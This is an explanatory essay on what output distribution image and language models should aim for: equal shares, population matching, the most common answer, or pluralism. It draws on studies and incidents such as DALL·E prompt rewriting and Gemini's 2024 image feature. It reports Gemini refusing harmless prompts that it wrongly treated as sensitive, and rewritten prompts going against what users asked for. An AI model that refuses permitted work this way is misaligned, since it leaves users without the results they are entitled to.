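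Hacker and colleagues give the example of a country where 60% of heart surgeons are white men. A model could reproduce that figure, reflect the make-up of the whole society, or show historically under-represented groups more often. The researchers call the choice an open normative question and favour depicting a more equitable society. But they think fully equal representation of every protected group in every context is impractical, because there are too many ethnic groups, and sex, age and disability multiply the combinations.

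Richter and colleagues suggest that this position might imply affirmative action, because Hacker and colleagues want models to show more variety than they usually do now. That inference seems weak. Many image models draw fewer women than they would if they matched labour statistics, so a supporter of matching could also ask for more variety. The terms are also unsettled. Richter and colleagues quote an earlier paper by Wachter and colleagues that warns against confusing substantive equality with a requirement for positive action.

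Technical work mostly uses equal shares as a measuring convention. Smith and colleagues complain that one group of studies, on how models encode prompts and images, adopts demographic parity without a well-justified target.

### How companies put it into practice

A company that wants more varied pictures can change the training data, the model or the prompt. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that after OpenAI removed graphic and explicit pictures from its training data, models trained on the remaining data sometimes drew more men and fewer women than before. This was probably because women appeared disproportionately in the sexual images that the filters removed. OpenAI developed a correction, but early users of DALL·E 2, who got access in April 2022, still reported biased pictures.

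In July 2022 OpenAI added a fix outside the model. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* says the fix applies when a prompt describes a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". The stated aim was to reflect the diversity of the world's population. That is population matching with a very broad reference population, and it coincides with equal shares only for sex.

OpenAI reported that, after the change, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. Since a probability can't exceed 100%, at most about 8% of users can have said so before. The figure suggests a large improvement from a very low starting point, but it doesn't show the proportions in the new pictures. NBC News' *No quick fix* reports that Max Woolf, a data scientist at BuzzFeed with early access, found the updated system less accurate at following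 his prompts, and that other testers had the same problem.

The announcement did not explain the mechanism. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) is much more open about the next version, which rewrites prompts:

1. The user types a short request into ChatGPT, such as "a portrait of a veterinarian".
2. GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT, expands it into a detailed prompt. OpenAI's instructions tell it to describe people more diversely when the request leaves their characteristics open.
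3. DALL·E 3 draws the expanded prompt, so a gap that the image model would have filled by habit now contains words describing gender or race.

Rewriting can serve any target. The result is close to equal shares if the language model picks each description equally often, and close to matching the population if it picks them in proportion to a census.

OpenAI also reported that rewriting prompts can change their meaning, introduce new biases and go against what the user wanted. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human features to things that weren't human. An attribute specified for one person could also affect another. In one test, the prompt specified a guitarist's ethnicity but not a violinist's. When the guitarist was described as Asian, the violinist tended to be Asian too, but the same did not happen with "African".

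Practical concerns also limited the fix. OpenAI scored several set-ups on how well they met its guidelines, using a scale that is only meaningful for comparing one set-up with another. The original instructions scored 60.8, improved instructions scored 64.0, and improved instructions plus a second rewriting step scored up to 77.1. OpenAI launched with the 64.0 version, citing speed and user experience among its reasons.

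When OpenAI tested DALL·E 3 again in March 2025, the results were far from equal. Prompts for one person produced men 86% of the time and white people 90% of the time. The early trial in 2023 had found that pictures of people tended to show white, young women. The gender skew may have reversed because the trial used whatever its users asked for, while the later test used a fixed set of prompts.

Smith and colleagues call prompt rewriting a superficial patch, because the underlying model keeps its associations and they return whenever someone uses it without the rewriting step. Friedrich and colleagues instead intervene inside the image model. When a prompt such as "firefighter" matches an entry in a lookup table, their method steers the image as it forms, with equal probability, either towards "female person" and away from "male person" or the reverse. Across 150 occupations, this brought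 the typical share of women to within 4 points of 50%, both for jobs that the model had drawn as mostly male and for those it had drawn as mostly female. The method worked less well for "dishwasher", which can also mean a machine.

### Gemini, February 2024

Google launched image generation of people in its Gemini app at the start of February 2024 and switched it off about three weeks later. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's account in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He explained that the feature ran on an image model called Imagen 2, which Google had tuned to avoid known problems such as violent or sexually explicit pictures. Because Gemini's users live all over the world, Google also wanted someone who asked for football players, or for a person walking a dog, to get a range of people.

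On 21 February, social media users began posting pictures in which Gemini had drawn the American Founding Fathers as people of colour. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports that other examples included colonial figures and the pope, and that Elon Musk called Gemini "woke" and "racist". Some users complained that they could not get a picture of a white man. Google paused the image feature on 22 February.

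Raghavan named two causes. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", so the model overcompensated on some requests. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless prompts that it wrongly treated as sensitive. Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any particular group, and that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get one.

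In a statement quoted by Morris, Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, said that Google designs image generation to reflect its global user base and would keep doing so for open-ended prompts. He said historical prompts needed further tuning.

### What diversity prompts cost in accuracy

The screenshots were a handful of bad cases, so they couldn't show how often diversity instructions cause errors. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured this in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They built a test of 756 groups of people from real historical events, 600 for race and 156 for gender. A language model proposed the events and labelled who took part, using passages from Wikipedia. Two people checked 130 entries and judged about 93% correct.

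They then asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 to draw each group, with and without one of two diversity instructions. One instruction asked for people "from diverse gender / racial groups". Software sorted the faces into seven racial groups, and the researchers scored each picture by the share of those seven groups it correctly included or left out.

| DALL·E 3, racial groups present | Score |
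|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 64.9% |
| With a diversity instruction | 56.6% and 56.4% |
| With the instruction and facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 68.6% and 69.5% |

(The pairs are for the two wordings.)

The paper's main result is an average relative fall of 11% in accuracy. For race, DALL·E 3 lost about 8 percentage points, so in a typical picture it got about 4.0 of the seven groups right instead of 4.5. Stable Diffusion lost 3 to 5 points. The gender results need more caution because the published table gives identical figures for both models under one of the instructions, which looks like a copying error.

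The first row of the table shows that even without a diversity instruction, DALL·E 3 got about a third of the groups wrong, and it usually drew more groups than had really been there. The face-sorting software may have caused some of these errors. Either way, most of the errors on this test did not come from the diversity instruction.

In the last row, Wan and colleagues had a language model look up who took part and add that to the prompt. The pictures were then more accurate than they had been with no diversity instruction. The loss of accuracy therefore comes largely from asking for variety without checking the facts.

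*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) tested ten language models on 16,000 questions about when to treat groups differently. Some of these questions have factual answers. For example, the US military draft applies only to men. The paper found that existing methods for reducing bias can backfire on such questions. A model that has learned to treat everyone alike is likely to do so even when the law treats groups differently.

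### Does Gemini refute equal shares?

Equal shares are a target only for details that a prompt leaves open. The Founding Fathers prompt settles race, since records show who the Founding Fathers were, and leaves open only things like posture and lighting. A supporter of equal shares can therefore agree with critics of a picture that gets the Founding Fathers' race wrong and still want half of all imaginary firefighters to be women.

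Google's stated aim was to reflect its global user base, which is a kind of matching with users as the reference population, not equal shares. A model that matched Google's users, or the world's population, would also draw most of the Founding Fathers as people of colour if it ignored the context. The incident counts against any target that a company applies to every prompt with a person in it.

In practice, though, equal shares need a reliable way to tell open prompts from closed ones, and mistakes do more harm than they would with a target closer to the facts. On OpenAI's test of prompts that should give only one result, DALL·E 3 got 8% of pictures wrong. At that rate, a product with millions of users would produce many wrong pictures for people to share. The GPT-4o image model got 3% wrong.

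Many prompts fall in between. "A surgeon in 1950s London" describes nobody in particular, but the date and place make some pictures much more typical than others. An even split between men and women would be misleading, though not strictly false. The worst-case argument sensibly implies that the shares should be only as equal as the evidence allows. That means mostly men for the surgeon and close to equal shares for "a happy person".

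### The political aftermath

In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. One of its opening examples is an unnamed AI model that changed the race or sex of the pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, which fits the complaints about Gemini. The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models must be truthful and prioritise historical accuracy, and developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless users ask for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and update their purchasing rules by March 2026.

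The order's first principle rules out what Gemini did, and so does any sensible version of equal shares. The order sets no target for "a firefighter", and choosing either 50% or 8% women involves a judgement about what to show. A developer that deliberately chose 50% might be able to comply by disclosing it, since vendors can meet the second principle partly through published documentation. The order covers only federal purchases, and it defines the models it covers by their ability to write text, even though its example is about pictures.

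Companies have meanwhile published less about diversity in their image models. The high point was OpenAI's March 2025 card, which compared the GPT-4o image model with DALL·E 3 on prompts for one person:

| | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts giving more than one gender in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts giving more than one race in 20 tries | 52% | 85% |

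Racial variety improved much more than gender variety. OpenAI said it would use the frequency of mixed results and the evenness of the distribution as its key measures of progress on gender. Neither figure appears in its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, or in the card for version 2.5, published in September. Both cards focus on harmful content and dangerous capabilities.

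Google has published even less. Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) mentions that specialist teams evaluated "representation" but gives no results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) advertises "historically accurate scenes", and the only diversity it lists among its tests is variety of style in non-natural images. The executive order can't fully explain these omissions, because the Imagen 4 card came out two months before it. Companies may still be testing privately, but outsiders now rely mainly on independent audits such as Balestri's for evidence.

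### Equal time for unequal opinions

Equal shares work less well for opinions than for faces. A picture of a woman running a company makes no false claim, but an answer that a safe vaccine is dangerous does. If 10% of people believe the vaccine is dangerous, a model that split its answers equally between "safe" and "dangerous" would give the false warning half the time, five times as often as a model that matched the population. Journalists call this false balance, giving two sides equal time when one has far better evidence.

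Switching to matching fixes this only when public opinion follows the evidence. If the public splits 50/50 on a question that the evidence has settled, matching and equal shares give the same bad result. The remedy, as with matching, is to filter out unreasonable answers first, but the filter has more of them to catch under equal shares. If one of three answers is unreasonable and has 10% support, a filter that misses 1% of such answers would let through about 3,300 in a million responses under equal shares, compared with 1,000 under matching.

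Unequal support is a less serious problem when the disagreement is about values. Under equal shares, "only at rush hour" would make up a third of the answers about the road charge, although only a tenth of residents favour it. Its low support doesn't make it wrong, but equal shares would mislead people who treat the model's answers as a sign of what the public thinks. A researcher or journalist who runs the prompt 1,000 times might well mistake the results for a poll.

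Equal treatment works better for arguments than for verdicts. Someone who asks for the best case for and against a road charge wants two equally careful arguments, however many people support each side. The model can add that 60% of residents are in favour, so that equal space doesn't suggest equal support. A model that gives only one verdict per response can't include that correction. Equal shares of verdicts are also easy to manipulate, because they depend on how someone lists the options. With three options, splitting "yes" into "yes" and "yes, with a discount for residents" would raise the supporters' share from a third to a half.

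## The case for the most common answer

Most people ask a model for one thing at a time. Someone who asks for a picture of a tree to put on a park sign wants visitors to recognise it as a tree, and someone who asks for a lunch recipe wants a dish they will probably like. Neither will see the other responses the model could have given, so the output distribution doesn't help them. On this view, the model should give each user the answer most likely to suit them. If the model knows nothing about the user, that is usually the most common answer.

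Always giving the most common answer also makes an assistant predictable. A company that tests an assistant before release wants its customers to get the answers it tested, and Sorensen and colleagues exempt such tightly controlled uses from matching the population. But any fixed answer, even the rarest, would be just as predictable, so the case for the most common answer in particular depends on how often it is right.

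### The right-or-wrong score

Suppose 70% of users want answer A, 30% want answer B, and the model can't tell them apart. A response scores one point if it is the answer the user wanted and nothing otherwise. If the model gives A with probability q, its average score is

```
0.7q + 0.3(1 − q)  =  0.3 + 0.4q
```

The score rises with q and is highest at q = 1. A model that always gives A is right 70% of the time, compared with 58% for a model that matches the users (q = 0.7) and 50% for one that gives equal shares.

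The same holds for any number of answers. If p_i is the share of users who want answer i and q_i is how often the model gives it, then

```
average score  =  p_1 q_1 + p_2 q_2 + ... + p_n q_n  ≤  largest p_i
```

because a weighted average of the shares can't exceed the largest share. Always giving the most common answer reaches that limit.

The log score, which favours matching, grades the model's whole distribution as a forecast, while the right-or-wrong score grades one response as a decision. For example, a weather forecaster should report a 30% chance of rain if that is the true chance, but someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella shouldn't take it on a random 30% of days.

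With two possible answers, however, the gain over matching is at most 12.5 percentage points, at a 75/25 split. At 51/49, always giving the more common answer is right 51% of the time, and matching is right 50% of the time. Gaining that one point means that 49% of users never get the answer they want, and a two-point shift in opinion would reverse every response.

The score also gives credit only for an exact match. Suppose 70% of an office would choose chicken for lunch and 30% are vegetarian. Chicken would suit 70% of the staff, but a vegetable curry might suit nearly all of them. For requests like this, the most common answer isn't the one most likely to suit people.

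### Why people match when they shouldn't

Psychologists have studied the 70/30 problem for decades, and adults often get it wrong. In a typical experiment, a participant predicts over hundreds of trials whether a ball will appear on the left or right of a screen. It appears on one side 70% of the time, at random. The best strategy, called maximising, is to choose that side every time. People rarely do this, according to *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*. They tend to choose each side about as often as the ball appears there, which psychologists call probability matching.

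Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022), in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, paid people to pick the winning shape in 240 trials. Participants picked the better shape about 70% of the time in the first 60 trials, and clearly more often by halfway through. They moved towards maximising faster when there were three shapes, with a 70/15/15 split. Baboons playing for food maximised even with two shapes, though they stopped when the experimenters reduced the penalty for wrong choices.

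Saldana and colleagues think people match because they are looking for a pattern. The search is easier with two shapes than with three, and it would help if a pattern existed. They also cite work by Koehler and James in which participants who had matched identified maximising as the better strategy when asked afterwards. Matching in these experiments seems to be a mistake that people can recognise, so human matching is a poor reason for a model to match.

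### Voting over a model's own answers

Developers already look for the most common answer when a question has a correct one. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) describes the standard method. The model works through a problem several times, with enough randomness to produce different lines of reasoning, and software returns the final answer that appears most often. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that taking the most common answer from 40 attempts raised the score of Google's 2022 model PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of school mathematics problems.

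Choosing the most common answer works even when most attempts are wrong, as long as the wrong answers differ from one another. If 30% of attempts reach the correct answer and no wrong answer gets more than 10%, the correct answer is the most common.

The same process can make a model worse. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that the vote converges on the model's most common answer, so accuracy levels off at the share of problems where that answer is correct. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A vote over 41 attempts has only about a 10% chance of being right, compared with 40% for a single attempt.

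Voting among a model's repeated answers supports giving the most common one only for factual questions, and only when the model's errors are scattered across different wrong answers. Each attempt at a factual question is evidence about a right answer that doesn't depend on the vote. An imaginary chief executive's sex has no right answer, so repeated attempts can show only the model's tendencies.

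### From one decision to a million users

The argument so far treats each response as a separate decision, but a deployed model makes the same decision for millions of people. The table shows what happens if a million users each ask once, with the same 70/30 split.

| Target | A users who get A (of 700,000) | B users who get B (of 300,000) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 700,000 | 0 | 700,000 |
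| Matching | 490,000 | 90,000 | 580,000 |
| Equal shares | 350,000 | 150,000 | 500,000 |

Giving the most common answer satisfies the most people, but it leaves everyone in the minority unsatisfied. The number of people satisfied doesn't determine whether that is fair.

The problem is worse if the same people are always in the minority. Suppose each user asks ten questions, all with a 70/30 split. If being in the minority on one question is unrelated to being in it on another, only about six of the million users will be in the minority all ten times. If the minority is the same group every time, 300,000 people will never get an answer that suits them. Tastes in cheese may be mostly unrelated to other preferences, but differences in religion, disability or ethnicity can affect which answers suit someone on many questions.

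A population can also suffer when everyone makes the same choice. Saldana and colleagues describe an example from Brennan and Lo, who argue that matching may have evolved because it protects populations. Suppose that in each generation, choice *a* lets animals reproduce with probability 0.7, choice *b* works exactly when *a* fails, and the outcome is the same for all the animals. Each animal does best by choosing *a*, but a population that always chooses *a* dies out the first time *a* fails, and its chance of lasting ten generations is under 3%. Saldana and colleagues doubt that this explains how people behave in the laboratory, where nothing similar is at stake. The argument still applies to policy, because a rule that is best for each individual can be dangerous when everyone follows it and the failures coincide. For example, if a million people get the same business idea from a model,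 they will all compete with one another.

The calculation also changes if users can try again. Bay and Yearick distinguish selection, returning one answer, from coverage, getting at least one correct answer in several attempts. Coverage is useful only if someone can recognise the correct answer, as the user can in matters of taste. The next table gives the chance that at least one response is the one the user wanted.

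| Tries | Most common answer | Matching | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 58% | 50% |
| 2 | 70% | 79% | 75% |
| 3 | 70% | 88% | 88% |
| 4 | 70% | 92% | 94% |

The most common answer is the best option for someone who asks only once, but the worst for anyone willing to ask again. The argument for it is therefore weak when people are looking for a company name, a story idea or a present, because they usually want several suggestions.

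Recognisability is also a limited reason to give the most common answer. A picture of a firefighter needs a helmet and a hose because viewers use them to identify the job, but the firefighter doesn't need to be a man. A designer could use the most common equipment and still vary the people, although some users may prefer a typical person as well.

### Amplification and the missing engineers

A model that always gives the most common answer amplifies imbalances in its training data as much as possible. If 25% of the engineers in its training pictures are women, none of the engineers it draws will be. Stable Diffusion, the model in the earlier engineer example, seemed to amplify the imbalance less, since about 10% of the engineers it drew were women. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) traced most of this apparent amplification to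 the captions.

Seshadri and colleagues compared the model's pictures of 62 occupations with the pictures it had learned from. For each occupation they generated 500 images with each of four prompts, and used software to classify the faces as male or female. They measured amplification as how much further the output was from an even split than the training pictures were:

```
amplification  =  |% women generated − 50|  −  |% women in training − 50|
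```

For engineers this is 40 − 25, or 15 percentage points. The average across occupations and prompts was 12.57 points.

But captions differ from the prompts that researchers use, because people tend to mention a person's sex when it is unexpected. In the training data, captions gave the person's sex for 68% of the pictures of female mechanics and 30% of those of male mechanics. A prompt that says only "engineer" therefore resembles captions that leave out the person's sex, and the pictures with those captions show fewer women. Women were 40% of the engineers in pictures whose captions gave a sex and 10% in the rest. They were also 10% of the engineers the model drew, so it had matched the pictures whose captions were most like its prompt.

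Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with training captions that were closer to the prompts:

| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that don't give a sex | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompt | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions together | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

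Mismatched captions therefore account for about two-thirds, and possibly more, of the apparent amplification (the fall from 12.57 to 4.35). For engineers, the power *a* falls from 2 to 1 when the comparison includes only pictures whose captions don't give a sex.

This changes the explanation and the remedy, but not what users see. A developer would need to correct a model that exaggerated its data, but if the model is reproducing a habit of caption writers, the developer could instead rewrite the captions to look more like real prompts, which is one of the remedies Seshadri and colleagues suggest. Their tests cover only two early versions of Stable Diffusion, so newer models may exaggerate more or less.

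### Sameness across models

If every company's model gave the most common answer, users couldn't avoid it by switching products. Language models are already close to this on simple questions. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree", eight times per model, and asked for one-word answers. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, and in 28 of the 96 categories a single answer took at least 80%. When Parikh asked the models simply to pick a word, they answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

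People's answers vary much more than the models' do. Parikh compared the models with published surveys in which people listed examples of a category, counting only each person's first answer. For trees, 31% of people listed "oak" first. Across 20 shared categories, the top answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20. The surveys used American undergraduates from around 2004, and listing examples is a slightly different task from naming one, but neither difference seems large enough to explain the gap.

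The census also raises a problem for supporters of the most common answer, because models' top answers often differ from people's. Parikh gave each model one vote, for its own most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with full survey data. The models' top answer matched people's in only five. Someone who asks a model for the popular choice may therefore get one that is popular mainly among models. When asked for fruits, 14% of people named "orange" first, but models gave it only 3 times in 828 answers.

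Evidence about longer responses is more disputed. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted the responses into lists of numbers and scored how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. The average similarity between a model's responses to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

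Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that a similarity score of 0.8 is hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues used responses to unrelated requests as a reference point, and these score only 0.1 to 0.2. But two responses to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, the typical similarity was about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' study, 61% of pairs did, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Much, but not all, of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question.

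The best-known example in the original paper is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two clusters of responses, a larger one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 of the original responses, from 43 models. Rivers appeared in 90% of them and weaving in about 3%, so one answer dominated, with many rare alternatives. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the river metaphor is also ancient and common among people, and that neither team knows how often people would choose it. Parikh's survey comparison provides that information for single words, but not for metaphors.

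Language models can also make what people write more alike. Parikh cites a study by Doshi and Hauser in which writers who had help from GPT-4 produced better stories that were also more similar to each other. In another, by Anderson and colleagues, people who used a language model to come up with ideas produced more similar ideas without noticing. Each writer in the first study had a good reason to accept the help, and the loss of variety showed only when the stories were read together.

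### Asking for variety

Defenders of the most common answer reply that users can ask for variety when they want it. A user who wants a female chief executive can type "female", and one who wants five lunch ideas can ask for five. The default then only has to suit people who haven't expressed a preference.

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) supports part of this reply. It sorts requests into eight types by which differences between responses would matter to a user. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" should get the same answer every time, while "Name one Spanish-speaking country" can have many answers. A model asked to roll an imaginary die is useless if it always rolls a four. Responses to a maths problem should keep the same answer but can vary in method, and stories and advice can vary in substance.

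Jain and colleagues' technique has the model classify the request, then tells it which kind of difference to produce. For a story, that might be a new plot or setting instead of new wording. They report that this increases variety where it is useful and keeps answers consistent where they should be. They also argue that variety may not reduce quality as much as earlier work suggested, because general measures of variety and quality ignore what the task requires.

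General requests for originality work less well. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the metaphor prompt on 15 models and 12 topics, including one that told the model to act as a poet known for startling imagery. The most effective rewordings cut the top idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the responses that had a clear main idea. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could have been chance. When Parikh asked 44 models for "an unusual fruit", the request mostly replaced one common answer with another, as 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan.

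So the reply is strong for users who can name what they want, weaker for those who want to be surprised, and weakest for those who don't realise anything is missing, like the participants who didn't notice that their ideas had become more alike. Schaeffer and colleagues note that companies could request variety themselves, through hidden instructions or rewritten prompts. That would help these users, but the company would no longer be using the most common answer as its default.

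## The case against any single default: show the range, or let the user choose

Each of the three targets suits some requests and fails on others. A simulated survey needs the population's proportions, a request for "a happy person" has no official figures to match, and a park sign needs a typical tree. Critics of fixed defaults conclude that developers shouldn't impose one target on every request. Sorensen and colleagues similarly write that each kind of pluralism has cases where developers may want to maximise it.

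The view has three practical forms. A model can report all the reasonable answers in one response, which is Overton pluralism. It can adopt whichever perspective the user names, which is steerable pluralism. Or the user can specify a target distribution, and software can try to match it and report how close it came.

### Reporting every reasonable answer

In political science, the Overton window is the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues apply the term to any question without a single correct answer. The window for a question x is the set of all its reasonable answers, meaning those with suggestive but inconclusive evidence or significant public support:

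```
W(x)  =  { y : y is a reasonable answer to x }
```

A response is Overton-pluralistic if it contains every reasonable answer to a question. Sorensen and colleagues suggest identifying the reasonable answers by surveying people, grouping similar answers, and then either polling people on which ones are reasonable or setting a minimum level of support.

For the road charge, an Overton-pluralistic response would explain that 60% of residents support it and give their main reasons, such as cleaner air. It would then do the same for the 30% who oppose it and the 10% who want it only at rush hour. Every user would get all three views, and the percentages would keep the views from seeming equally common.

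Sorensen and colleagues expect showing the range to help most with advice, because models often sound confident while giving different advice on different occasions. But it makes the answer longer and leaves the decision to the user.

### How much of the range models cover

Post-training had already moved some models toward showing the range of views by 2023. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 2 with the version Meta trained further as a chat assistant. They collected five responses from each version to each of 434 short questions on controversial topics, and had GPT-4 sort the responses into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The pretrained version mostly took one side, whereas the chat version mostly gave both, in responses about 11 times as long, and was much more consistent from one run to the next.

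The chat version's responses therefore varied less from one to the next, but each response covered a wider range. On a second set of open-ended questions, Lake and colleagues found that when the pretrained version's response included something the chat version had left out, that response tended to be unhelpful. A multiple-choice survey can't detect a wider range within a response, because the model has to pick one option.

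Giving "both" sides is a low bar, since many questions have more than two. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, set a higher one with OvertonBench. Their score for a response is the share of viewpoints it covers:

```
coverage  =  (viewpoints covered) / (viewpoints in the window)
```

A weighted version counts each viewpoint in proportion to the share of people who hold it. The result can differ a lot from the unweighted version, as in the road-charge survey.

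| Views the response covers | Coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Yes, no | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| No, rush hour only | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| All three | 1.00 | 1.00 |

To find the viewpoints, Poole-Dayan and colleagues recruited 1,208 Americans who matched the country's mix of age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each participant took three of the 60 questions. For each question, they wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well responses from eight models represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and counted a group as covered if its average rating was at least 4.

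The eight models covered 39% of viewpoints on average, from 35% for Google's Gemma 3 to 42% for DeepSeek V3. Even if each group could pick the model that represented it best, coverage would reach only 69%. On the weighted score, seven of the models did worse than a hypothetical response that satisfied only the largest group on each question. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better.

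These scores probably exaggerate how much the models leave out. Someone who finds their view in one paragraph of a five-paragraph answer may feel only partly represented and give it a 3. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with the automated version of the test, in which a language model predicts people's ratings. The model often predicts higher ratings for a response that takes one side than for one that presents several, which is the opposite of what the benchmark is meant to reward. The paper's solution is to have the model check whether the response contains at least one clear perspective that matches the person's view.

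A perfect score may also be unrealistic, since few people would cover every view in one answer. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes a fairer test, a benchmark by Majer and colleagues that compares models' book reviews with an equal number of reviews by people.

A model can also raise its coverage score by listing more views, including ones that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani recommend also reporting validity, the share of listed views that people support. A response that gives the three road-charge views and invents a fourth has a coverage of 1 but a validity of 0.75. Wu and Bodhwani found only four studies of Overton pluralism that met their criteria, and none examined countries or subgroups separately. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) adds that existing studies don't discuss which topics the models omit. A model with 39% coverage might be skipping fringe positions,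 or it might be skipping the same large group every time.

People who already have an opinion may be the most likely to get a narrow answer. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) split the comments in about 1,200 Reddit threads into separate claims and checked how many of them the models' answers covered. Coverage fell when the prompt included the user's own belief. The models were also poor at ranking opinions by popularity, so they should take figures like 60/30/10 from a poll instead of guessing them. Reddit's users are not typical of the public, and Mundada and colleagues accept that their results describe that platform.

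Disputes over facts have received less attention. *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?* tested four models on 1,139 factual claims from the database Wikidata on which authorities disagree. None of the models reliably mentioned the dispute, and letting them reason first made the results worse overall.

### Adopting the perspective the user names

Steerable pluralism leaves the choice to the user. Sorensen and colleagues call a model steerable with respect to a set of attributes, such as cultures, schools of philosophy or particular values, if its answer to a question faithfully reflects whichever attribute in the set it is given. A user could ask how a shopkeeper would see the road charge, or how a utilitarian would see a moral dilemma.

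*Steerable Pluralism* (2025) found no suitable benchmark for testing whether a model can follow a chosen perspective, so it reworked two datasets in which people had labelled several responses to each question. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) gives the model a scenario, such as stealing food to feed orphans, and a perspective, such as the right to life. The model must pick the response that fits the perspective.

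A model that changes its answer when asked hasn't necessarily changed it in the right way. Wu and Bodhwani propose measuring how much closer steering brings the model to the people it is supposed to represent:

```
improvement  =  (distance before steering)  −  (distance after steering)
```

Suppose that motorists split 30/60/10 on the road charge, and a model's default is the city's 60/30/10. Its total variation distance from the motorists is 0.3. When a user asks for a motorist's view, the model shifts to 5/90/5. The shift is in the right direction but goes too far, so the distance is still 0.3. The model now exaggerates motorists' views instead of giving those of the average resident. Durmus and colleagues saw the same kind of overshoot when they asked a model to answer as a Russian.

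Some models also argue for only a narrow range of political positions, even when given other roles. *POW* (2025) placed 27 models on a political map that runs from left to right and from liberal to authoritarian. Most started on the liberal left. When given other roles, each model would argue for positions covering between 1% and 67% of the map, and only seven models covered more than half. A user who wants a perspective outside a model's range can't get it by asking.

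Some refusals are deliberate. Sorensen and colleagues accept that developers may want to rule out attributes such as hateful ideologies, which means deciding which perspectives are acceptable. They also warn that broad labels can hide differences among the people they describe.

Steering can also narrow what a user sees. A conservative who always asks for a conservative answer may never meet a good argument on the other side. That is a reasonable choice, but Mundada and colleagues found that coverage drops when users mention a belief without asking for a matching answer. A model should treat "I support the charge" as information about the user, not as a request to leave out the objections.

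### Declaring a target

The third form lets the user choose the distribution itself. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, built a system that does this for pictures of people. They don't try to establish which target is correct. They want whoever chooses one to state it openly, so that others can check the results against it. The system works as follows:

1. The user chooses a goal, such as equal shares, US statistics, world statistics or their own percentages.
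2. If the goal depends on statistics, a language model (GPT-4o) looks up the figures for the prompt. It returns each group's share, its sources and a confidence score between 0 and 1. In one example for "doctor", it returned 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, with a confidence of 0.82.
3. If there are no figures or the confidence is too low, the system falls back on equal shares of six skin types, from very light to very dark. The user can replace this fallback with another distribution.
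4. The language model writes a separate prompt for each group, such as "a doctor who is Asian". The system divides the pictures between these prompts by multiplying each group's share by the number of pictures and rounding.
5. An image model draws the pictures, and software estimates the skin tone of each face.
6. If the target was a distribution of skin tones, the system calculates an alignment error.

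With q_i as the target share of group i and p_i as its share in the pictures, the error is

```
alignment error  =  (p_1 − q_1)² + (p_2 − q_2)² + ... + (p_n − q_n)²
```

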